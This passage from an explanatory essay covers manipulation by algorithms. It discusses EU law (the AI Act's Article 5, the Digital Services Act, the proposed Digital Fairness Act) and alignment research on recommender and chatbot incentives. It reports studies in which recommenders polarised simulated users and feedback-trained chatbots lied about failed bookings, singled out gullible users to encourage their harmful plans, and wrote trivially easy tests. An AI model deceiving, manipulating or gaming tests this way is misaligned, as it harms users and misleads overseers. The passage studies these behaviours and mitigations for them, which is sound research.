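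Susser adds an argument about attention. The philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that a carpenter who is used to a hammer thinks about the nail and notices the hammer only when it breaks. Similarly, people who are used to their phones notice the messages and pictures, not the software that chose them. Susser concludes that this makes them very easy to manipulate.

On the hidden-influence account, which Susser helped to write, a manipulator hides the influence on purpose, but here users overlook it because of their own habits. People also stop noticing their spectacles, and that doesn't make opticians manipulative. Invisibility may give a manipulator an opportunity, but it isn't evidence of manipulation.

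Most of Susser's examples involve misleading people. When Garmin's fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it listed healthy work habits, one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Uber used to show its drivers coloured maps of high-fare areas with the exact premiums. In 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours, so drivers who had learned to follow them could no longer tell what they would earn.

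He proposes that firms disclose what their systems are for and how they work, that interfaces sometimes draw attention to themselves, and that designers be required to show beyond doubt that their systems advance users' interests. Few shops could meet that last standard for any page, because their pages are also meant to sell things.

### Behaviour modification and the European declarations

Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, published in English the same month as the conference, reached a much larger audience. Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argued that technology companies collect far more data than they need to improve their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses. In her account, the companies move from predicting behaviour to modifying it because influencing what people do is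 the surest way to make a prediction come true.

Zuboff describes three ways of shaping people's behaviour. Tuning uses well-timed cues, including nudges. Herding changes people's surroundings so that they have few other options. Conditioning rewards the desired behaviour until it becomes a habit, a method she traces to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. One of her main examples is the phone game *Pokémon Go*, whose makers charged businesses for drawing players to their premises.

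Of the methods Zuboff describes, only tuning has much to do with cognitive biases. Conditioning, as in Skinner's experiments with pigeons, can change behaviour through rewards without any error of reasoning. The writer Cory Doctorow objected in 2020 that Zuboff believed the companies' own sales talk about how well they can persuade. The weak evidence for personality-matched advertising supports him, although her account of why companies want predictable users does not depend on whether such advertising works.

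In February 2019 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and then with 47 member states, issued a non-binding declaration on "the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes". It stated that machine learning tools have a growing capacity to influence emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally, and that personalised persuasion may affect people's "cognitive autonomy". It urged governments to consider protections beyond data protection law. Scholars had mostly argued that such manipulation was a danger, but the declaration presented it as an existing capacity. The best-known measurement at the time, Facebook's experiment with emotional posts, had found only a tiny effect.

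Two months later, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. Stahl (2023), in *Manipulation*, quotes the principle that AI systems should not unjustifiably "coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". The guidelines also warn of influences that are hard to detect because they may use "sub-conscious processes". "Condition" and "herd" are two of Zuboff's three terms, but that could be a coincidence.

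Yeung is a better-documented link. She was a member of the EU group and of the Council of Europe's expert committee on AI and human rights, for which she wrote a study of responsibility. Her colleagues in both places probably knew her argument about hypernudges. Her membership does not show that she wrote either passage, especially since the EU group had 52 members.

Stahl's chapter also shows how weak evidence could become accepted in AI ethics. Its two main cases are Cambridge Analytica and the marketing study of "prime vulnerability moments" that Calo had used. In the Cambridge Analytica case, Stahl argues that it is reasonable to say AI played a causal role in the American election and the Brexit referendum of 2016, because both were so close that a small change would have reversed them. But a close result shows only that a small effect would have been enough to change the outcome, and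 doesn't show that AI had such an effect.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius reported that officials illustrated the ban with an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers drive for too long. The example reflects the old idea of subliminal advertising, and a ban limited to such techniques would have excluded almost everything that Calo, Yeung and Susser wrote about.

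The European Parliament widened the draft in 2023 to include "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and most of that wording survived into the Act, which became law in 2024. The adopted text, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, begins with two related bans:

| Element | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Any that exploits a listed vulnerability |
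| Listed vulnerability | Not required | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion of behaviour | As the objective or the effect | As the objective or the effect |
| Impaired decision | The person is appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and decides differently as a result | Not required |
| Significant harm | Actual or reasonably likely, to a person or group | Actual or reasonably likely, to a person |

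Article 5 bans a system only if it meets all of the conditions, as *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains for the first ban.

The wording on impaired decisions comes almost unchanged from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which predates *Nudge*. The directive defined distorting consumers' behaviour as appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. Behavioural research appears mainly in the Act's explanatory passages. Recital 29 warns of AI that deceives people "by nudging them into decisions" in a way that impairs their autonomy. It presents nudging as a means of deception, whereas Thaler and Sunstein thought a nudge could be good or bad.

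Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identifies the underlying goal of both Article 5 bans as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Yet neither ban applies unless significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Article 5 therefore does not cover a shopper who was deceived into buying shoes that were a bargain, although Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would say she has a complaint.

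### A countdown clock for anxious customers

Suppose the travel site's software learns that a false ten-minute countdown makes anxious visitors more likely to buy insurance, and shows it only to them. Among these visitors, 18 percent buy insurance, compared with 10 percent when they see a plain page.

The clock is deceptive because its deadline is false, though it is not subliminal, since buyers can see it. It also distorts behaviour, because 8 of every 18 buyers would not have bought without it. Nobody can tell which 8, but the site's own trials would show the overall effect. A regulator without those records would find this effect harder to show, because messages urging people to act now did not work in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. The buyers decided on false information, so the condition about informed decisions is probably met too.

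The case most likely fails on harm. Recital 29 refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on people's health or finances, and an unnecessary $40 policy hardly qualifies. A lawyer could argue that the ban also mentions harm to groups, and that $40 from each of a million people is a large sum, but it is uncertain whether a court would add up small losses this way. The second ban does not apply, because ordinary anxiety is not on its list of vulnerabilities. If the software were selling expensive loans to people behind on their rent, both bans might well apply.

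Consumer law applies much more easily to a false countdown clock. The 2005 directive lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to make people decide at once. No one has to prove significant harm or that the seller used AI.

In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the booking site ebookers, which had added cancellation insurance to flights unless customers removed it. The court did not need a theory of cognitive bias to decide the case, because an EU regulation on air services already required customers to opt in to such extras. It held that this requirement covered insurance from another company.

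### A recommender that nobody designed to manipulate

Suppose the developers of a video app train its recommender system to maximise viewing time. A lonely fifteen-year-old keeps watching when the system shows her videos about dieting, so it shows her more of them. Nobody at the company chose this or knows about it.

She can see every video, and each may be accurate, so the first ban depends on whether the technique is "purposefully manipulative". Under the Act, an effect on behaviour is enough, even without an objective, but the word "purposefully" seems to require intention. Under *Recital 29*, the provider need not have intended the harm, but it is still unclear whether someone must have intended the technique itself.

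The European Commission's 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for example from its training data or from people's feedback. But the guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so a court could still read the word "purposefully" more narrowly.

The second ban suits this case better because the viewer's age is a listed vulnerability, an effect on her behaviour is enough, and the text requires no particular technique. The main difficulty would be proving that the recommendations changed her behaviour and made significant harm likely. The ban would probably not apply if she were a lonely thirty-year-old.

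In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised Parliament's draft for leaving its central terms undefined. On a narrow definition, a technique is subliminal if people cannot perceive the stimulus. Franklin and colleagues prefer a broader definition, which covers techniques where people are likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on them. This would include a recommender system, but also the placement of salad at the front of a cafeteria counter, because few diners know how position affects their choices. Under the broader definition, whether a technique was banned would therefore depend mostly on the conditions on distortion of behaviour and harm.

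They propose a behavioural test for "purposefully" that does not require a mind. A system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring it about, and benefits from it. Whether the recommender passes this test for the dieting videos depends on which outcome the regulator names. It passes if the outcome is that the girl keeps watching, because it predicts viewing time, records it and gets a higher score for it. It probably fails if the outcome is that she worries more about her weight, which it does not measure.

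Franklin and colleagues also wanted the Act to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. A system might change what someone wants this year and affect what she does only much later, when the cause would be hard to trace. The final Act still mentions only behaviour. They also asked lawmakers to extend the draft's protection of "personality traits" to other psychological traits, such as suggestibility. Lawmakers instead removed personality traits from the list. Given the evidence on personality-matched advertising, the removal may matter less than it seems. But the final list also omits temporary states such as grief or exhaustion, which Calo thought firms would exploit.

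Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's mental state over months of seemingly insignificant conversations, in which no single message need be manipulative. Krook also doubts that labelling chatbots as machines will help, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is, and there is some evidence that labels increase their trust.

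### Enforcement and the Digital Services Act

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since February 2025, but no authority seems to have announced a fine for manipulation under them by early December 2026. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Act's first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI companies' laboratories. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that a further Article 5 ban, on AI-made intimate images without consent, took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

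The Act also covers manipulation in a separate part on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect these models and fine their providers up to 3 percent of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's list of systemic risks includes "harmful manipulation" alongside loss of control, a central worry of alignment researchers (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

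The Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since 2024, takes a simpler approach. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban does not depend on the use of AI, a listed vulnerability or significant harm. One of the Act's recitals says that platforms should not be "deceiving or nudging" their users, again using "nudging" as a name for misconduct.

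But as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the article applies only to platforms, and not to practices that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law already covers. It therefore excludes the false clock on a shop's own website and most cookie notices. It still covers, for example, how hard a platform makes it to report illegal content.

In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for breaking Article 25. X had sold blue check marks, which once showed that it had verified an account, without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. The deception was the same for every user, and the Commission did not need to show that an algorithm had found anyone's weak point.

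Another part of the law is more useful for a recommender whose effects nobody designed. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to users' mental health. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not done enough about features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations. This duty does not depend on purpose, because a company can fail to control a risk that nobody meant to create.

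### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to close the gap that Article 25 leaves. The act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions on it, so companies do not have to follow it.

Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders to run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also ban certain dark patterns in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*, Euronews saw the text before publication and counted ten banned patterns, including false claims of low stock, nagging pop-ups and pre-ticked extras. Fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

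A harm threshold like the AI Act's would miss most of what the proposal is meant to address. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That is about €30 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people.

The proposal would also count people as vulnerable if a sufficiently grave "misfortune or circumstance" impairs their judgment, not only if they are of a certain age or have a disability. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, but a quarrel with one's wife, as in Calo's example of the florist, probably would not.

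DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) had called for more, arguing that exploiting "digital vulnerability" should itself count as a breach of a trader's professional duties. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the article on advertising omits this ban. The article covers only advertisements aimed at minors or based on sensitive data such as health or religion. Advertising that adapts to an individual adult's weak moments, the practice Calo and Susser feared most, would have to come under the general rules.

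The recommender fares better. Sibony and colleagues note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so consumer law would protect people's time as well as their money. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) observes that this proposal and a recent one on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Services would have to let users switch off features that are, in Stanciuc's words, "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use. If that result was foreseeable, a company could not excuse itself by saying that its software had discovered the feature.

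Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves too much to users. The evidence on defaults supports this objection. If a compulsive feature is on by default, most people will probably leave it on, and those who use the app most compulsively may be the least likely to turn it off. If a rule required such features to be off by default, the same inertia would protect users.

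## How alignment researchers derive manipulation from incentives

If a company is held responsible for compulsive features it should have foreseen, it needs a way to predict what its software will learn to do. Alignment researchers approach this problem by looking at which behaviour training rewards. They treat a change in users as a danger if it would raise the score that a system learns to maximise.

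In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly capable AI system would have reason to seek things such as resources and its own survival, almost whatever its final goal. Persuading people is one way to get them. A system whose only goal was to compute digits of pi could compute them faster if it persuaded its operators to buy more computers. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the idea closer to existing technology. He suggested that a recommender system, without any general intelligence, could get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable.

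### The user as part of the environment

Russell's argument concerns reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions lead to the highest total. Training looks for the way of acting that maximises

expected total reward = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E means the average over chance, r₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The program's actions change its environment, which then affects later rewards. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent. For a recommender system, it includes the user, with her tastes, beliefs and moods.

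In an invented example, a video app shows a user two videos, one after the other, and earns one point for each click. Video A has a 0.5 chance of a click and leaves her taste unchanged, so the next video also has a 0.5 chance. Video B appeals to her slightly less now, but it gives her a taste for similar videos, which she is then very likely to click.

| First video | Expected clicks now | Expected clicks later | Total |
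|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system with γ = 0 counts only the first step and shows A, while a system with γ = 1 counts both steps equally and shows B. B has the higher total when 0.4 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true for any γ above 0.25, so even a system that heavily discounts the future would change the viewer's taste.

The calculation is the same however B changes her, whether B is a frightening rumour that keeps her looking for more or the first lesson of a good astronomy course. The viewer does not have to be making a mistake, unlike the customers of Hanson and Kysar's competing firms.

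Some real recommenders count later rewards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system now running on several parts of the image-sharing site Pinterest. Its rewards include deeper engagement later in a session and new uses of the site beyond a person's established interests. In live tests, it improved engagement and retention. Rewarding the system for these new uses creates an incentive to change what users like, although many users may welcome a new interest.

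### Finding an incentive in a diagram

A designer can look for such incentives before training a system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which map a decision problem. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing affects another. In the video example, arrows run from the choice of video to immediate clicks and to the viewer's taste, and another runs from her taste to later clicks.

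Everitt and colleagues say a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over part of its environment if its best policy would earn a different amount had that part responded to a different action. The best choice here is B, which earns 1.3. If the app showed B but the viewer's taste developed as it would have after A, the app would earn 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The app therefore has an instrumental control incentive over her taste, and the difference of 0.4 is the reward it gains by changing that taste.

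Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing being influenced, to the reward. The check is easy because the designer needs no numbers. But almost any recommender whose users learn from what they see will have such a path. The diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is, as they acknowledge, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what affects what.

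An incentive is also different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from controlling something. This distinction helps with the false countdown clock that software found, a case the hidden-influence account struggles to cover. An incentive requires only a path in the diagram from the page, through the shopper's belief about the deadline, to the sale. But the same path exists when the deadline is real, so manipulation must involve more than an incentive. In 2023 Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger made incentives one of four parts of their characterisation of manipulation.

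### How short-sighted training can fail

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training the system on immediate clicks alone may not solve the problem, even though B's advantage comes later. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a recommender's users return with different tastes.

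Some alignment researchers say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the training method keeps the system from learning to act on it, and revealed if a system with enough capacity and experience would learn to act on it. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another way of raising the score is easier.

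To find out which training methods reveal an incentive, they built a very simple game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure because, though harmless in this game, it stands for any action that gives up reward now to change the environment for later.

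Ordinary short-sighted programs passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program still learned only from immediate rewards, but large populations often came to cooperate. Selection favours programs that are doing well at that moment, which gives an advantage to those that cooperated in the previous round.

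Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. Even without selection, a short-sighted version of it failed in three of five runs. A program that usually repeats its last move mostly receives a reward of −0.5 after defecting and 0 after cooperating, so it can wrongly rate cooperation as the better immediate choice.

This is a practical worry because selection can happen outside the software. A company that tries several short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one with the best monthly figures may be selecting for influence on users in the same way.

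Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where readers became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and came back more often if they liked the articles. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster, and changed interests more overall. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, perhaps because less accurate ones could not respond to the incentive. The simulation shows that a company can alter what a recommender does to its users without altering the score the recommender maximises. It is not evidence that real news sites change their readers in these ways, because the simulation assumed these effects.

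The researchers tried to fix this with "context swapping", which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program benefits from its investment. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### A recommender that polarised its users

Far-sighted recommenders have no such barrier to begin with. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines "user tampering" as influencing people's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. The paper calls tampering learnable if the system could raise its expected reward this way. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations could not change users.

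The second definition separates what a system does from what it has an incentive to do. But researchers can train the comparison system only in a simulation, because it requires users whom recommendations cannot change, and no such users exist outside one.

In their simulation, a recommender offered each user 30 political articles in a row, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking either of the others. Some research suggests that seeing a lot of content from the other side can harden people's views, so Kasirzadeh and Evans made each opposing article raise the user's chance of clicking on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.

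They trained the recommender with a far-sighted form of Q-learning. In the first quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their views. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked them, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed mostly centrist articles to the centrist, whom it could not polarise. It treated users who were not in its training in the same ways.

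A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. With 23 articles left after the first quarter, showing the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles would get about 9 clicks (23 × 0.4). Showing 8 right-wing articles and then 15 left-wing ones would get about 12 (8 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.75), assuming the 8 articles bring the user all the way to the limit.

Yet a crude alternative earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first third of the articles and then sticking with whichever had done best. This rule also shows each user about three opposing articles, so it polarises people slightly by accident. This is encouraging for regulators because it suggests that a recommender might give up deliberate polarisation without losing many clicks. But training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy, so a firm would have to look for the alternative on purpose.

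It is much harder to tell whether real recommenders do anything similar. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that temporarily changed what a recommender showed. In the paper's model, any lasting effect comes from the recommender, which learned from people's responses and then changed their feeds. If someone keeps clicking on cookery videos after a promotion ends, for example, she may have a new taste for cookery, or the app may be showing her more of it. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using click records alone.

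### Chatbots that singled out gullible users

Companies can also train chatbots on their users' approval, which is free to collect and closely tied to commercial success. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, it talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. Training then made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

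The researchers used four settings:

- Users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool failed, which they could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether they should travel.
- Users in a therapy-like conversation wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. It learned to encourage them.
- Users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. It learned to leave out the dangers, and many more of them went ahead.
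- Users asked about politics. It learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. For the therapy conversations, the researchers then made most users sensible and only a few gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2 percent were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the gullible users' descriptions did not explicitly say they were gullible. In effect, the chatbot had learned to pick out the kind of people on the "sucker lists" that Calo found on sale, though nobody had asked it to.

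On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this chatbot scored the same as the original model. Adding conventional safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Larger models from a different family, Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour.

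The main weakness of the experiment is that its users were simulated. The researchers decided what these users would reward, so the experiment shows that training can find and exploit a vulnerability in a small minority, but not how many real people have it. Williams and colleagues also concede that the third setting is unrealistic, because its users always enjoyed the harmful activity and were then happier with the chatbot.

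Their results add another problem for short-sighted training. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and a flattering reply earned its thumbs up immediately, so the chatbot could win approval without planning ahead. Training over up to ten steps did not make the behaviour much worse, but the researchers suspect their method was too unstable at that length for a fair test.

In a later experiment, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for an audience's approval. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Among other results, they report that the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The same training lowered Llama's share from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

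Under another training method, misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, while its success with buyers barely changed. If the misleading claims did not win customers, a reward for winning customers cannot fully explain them. Some of the gain in persuasiveness did carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The same rewards can therefore produce more deception in one model and less in another, and the incentive alone is not enough to predict which.

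### Ignoring the reward from changed users

If short-sightedness is not enough, a designer can try to remove the incentive itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes parts of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate" when a good outcome is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A path-specific objective leaves out any reward the system would gain by changing those beliefs, so the designer does not have to score them.

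In the video example, the system would score both videos as if the viewer's taste developed the way it does after A. Video A is still worth 1.0, but B drops to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the system shows A even though it considers both steps.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. With a path-specific objective, the program calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. The method removes the incentive to cause a change, but the program can still respond to changes that happen anyway.

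To use this method, a designer must estimate how users would have changed without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how tastes usually develop, or holding tastes fixed. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed something similar to the last option, rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences.

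Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who becomes interested in politics on her own would still get recommendations based on her old tastes. A designer could update the model regularly, but the updates would also include any changes the recommender had already caused.

When Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger's news simulation, all three versions slowed the change in readers' tastes with little loss of accuracy. Tastes still drifted because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more by repeating the same topics. Removing the incentive is safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Removing it would not help a user whose favourite videos also happen to radicalise her, and it would not reliably protect the fifteen-year-old who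 keeps watching videos about dieting if each video produces viewing time immediately.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on its immediate reward plus a human overseer's rating of how useful each action is likely to be later. The overseer must give this rating without seeing what the action leads to. If B is the start of a good astronomy course, the overseer can rate it highly, and if B is a frightening rumour, the overseer can mark it down. Useful teaching can therefore earn a reward that a strict path-specific objective would remove.

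In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. MONA avoided this, and its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. But MONA does not prevent flattery within a single reply, so it would probably not have stopped the therapy chatbot. A system trained this way still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's likely effects, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot understand. MONA's creators do not recommend it for today's systems.

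### Which changes count as natural

Another approach is to measure how much a recommender changes people's preferences and penalise it for changing them too much. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a neural network on records of simulated users' choices. The network inferred the users' changing preferences and predicted how a new recommender would affect them, so that a company could check those effects before releasing it.

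To decide which changes were suspicious, they compared the preferences people developed under each recommender with two standards. One was the preferences they started with. The other was how their preferences would have evolved if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers call "natural" change. They then scored the items that users chose by their actual preferences and by both standards:

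| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty did best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create. By the other two standards, users would have given what they chose a slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less. Training the far-sighted recommender with the penalty greatly improved its results on those two standards, as expected, because the training rewarded it for them. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a platform might disagree.

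The simulation favoured manipulation because its design made users with certain preferences more predictable, and so more engaged. The bigger difficulty is defining "natural". The researchers would ideally know how people's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything available. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but they depend on what the catalogue contains. If half the videos on an app promoted gambling, a growing taste for gambling might count as natural. A random feed is no more neutral than a cafeteria whose director arranges the dishes at random, and choosing it as the standard is a value judgement.

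Judging a system by users' initial preferences instead creates a bias against learning. A language app that turned a bored beginner into an enthusiast would score badly, because it would be judged by the beginner's original lack of interest. Krueger and colleagues had warned that removing an incentive to change people is different from creating an incentive to keep them the same, since good arguments and evidence ought to change people's minds.

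*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise: a system may influence someone's preferences, but only by a limited amount in a single step and in total. It measures the shift against a baseline that depends on cultural and developmental context. The limits would slow a harmful recommender, but they restrict the size of a change more than its direction. A brilliant teacher could exceed them while an app that gently encouraged gambling stayed within them, so the choice of baseline still matters a great deal.

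Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine the choice more generally. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who initially hates them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is zero after two exposures and rises with every one after that. If it always goes by his initial preferences, it never shows him any. But the same rule would keep showing conspiracy theories to someone who believed them at the start, even if he might otherwise have come to doubt them.

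They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either encourages influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. They also point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same rewards. If the system persuades Bob to take up running, which he hates on the first day and loves from then on, most people would probably approve.

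Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases. But a video app that maximises clicks records only that Bob keeps clicking, whereas a friend who takes him running can see whether it is doing him good.

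## How alignment researchers used research on cognitive bias

Alignment researchers would like AI systems to judge whether something is good for a person, as a friend can by watching and talking to them. Researchers have long known that people's behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Many had read Tversky and Kahneman well before chatbots were widely used, but at first they applied the psychology mainly to their own thinking.

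### Watching one's own biases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, contributed two chapters to the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), one about AI and one about biases. He circulated the drafts together in an email, *Two draft papers* (2006). The chapter on biases, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), presents the psychologists' findings as mistakes that people assessing such risks are likely to make.

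Yudkowsky described an experiment in which researchers asked business students who were due to fly to Bangkok what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. Students offered cover for the flight home would pay $17.19 on average, while others offered cover for the whole trip would pay $7.44. Hanson and Kysar would probably have noticed that an insurer could charge more for covering less. Yudkowsky inferred that people trying to prevent disasters might spend more on diplomacy to avert one particular war than on a defence against any attacker, because the particular war is easier to picture.

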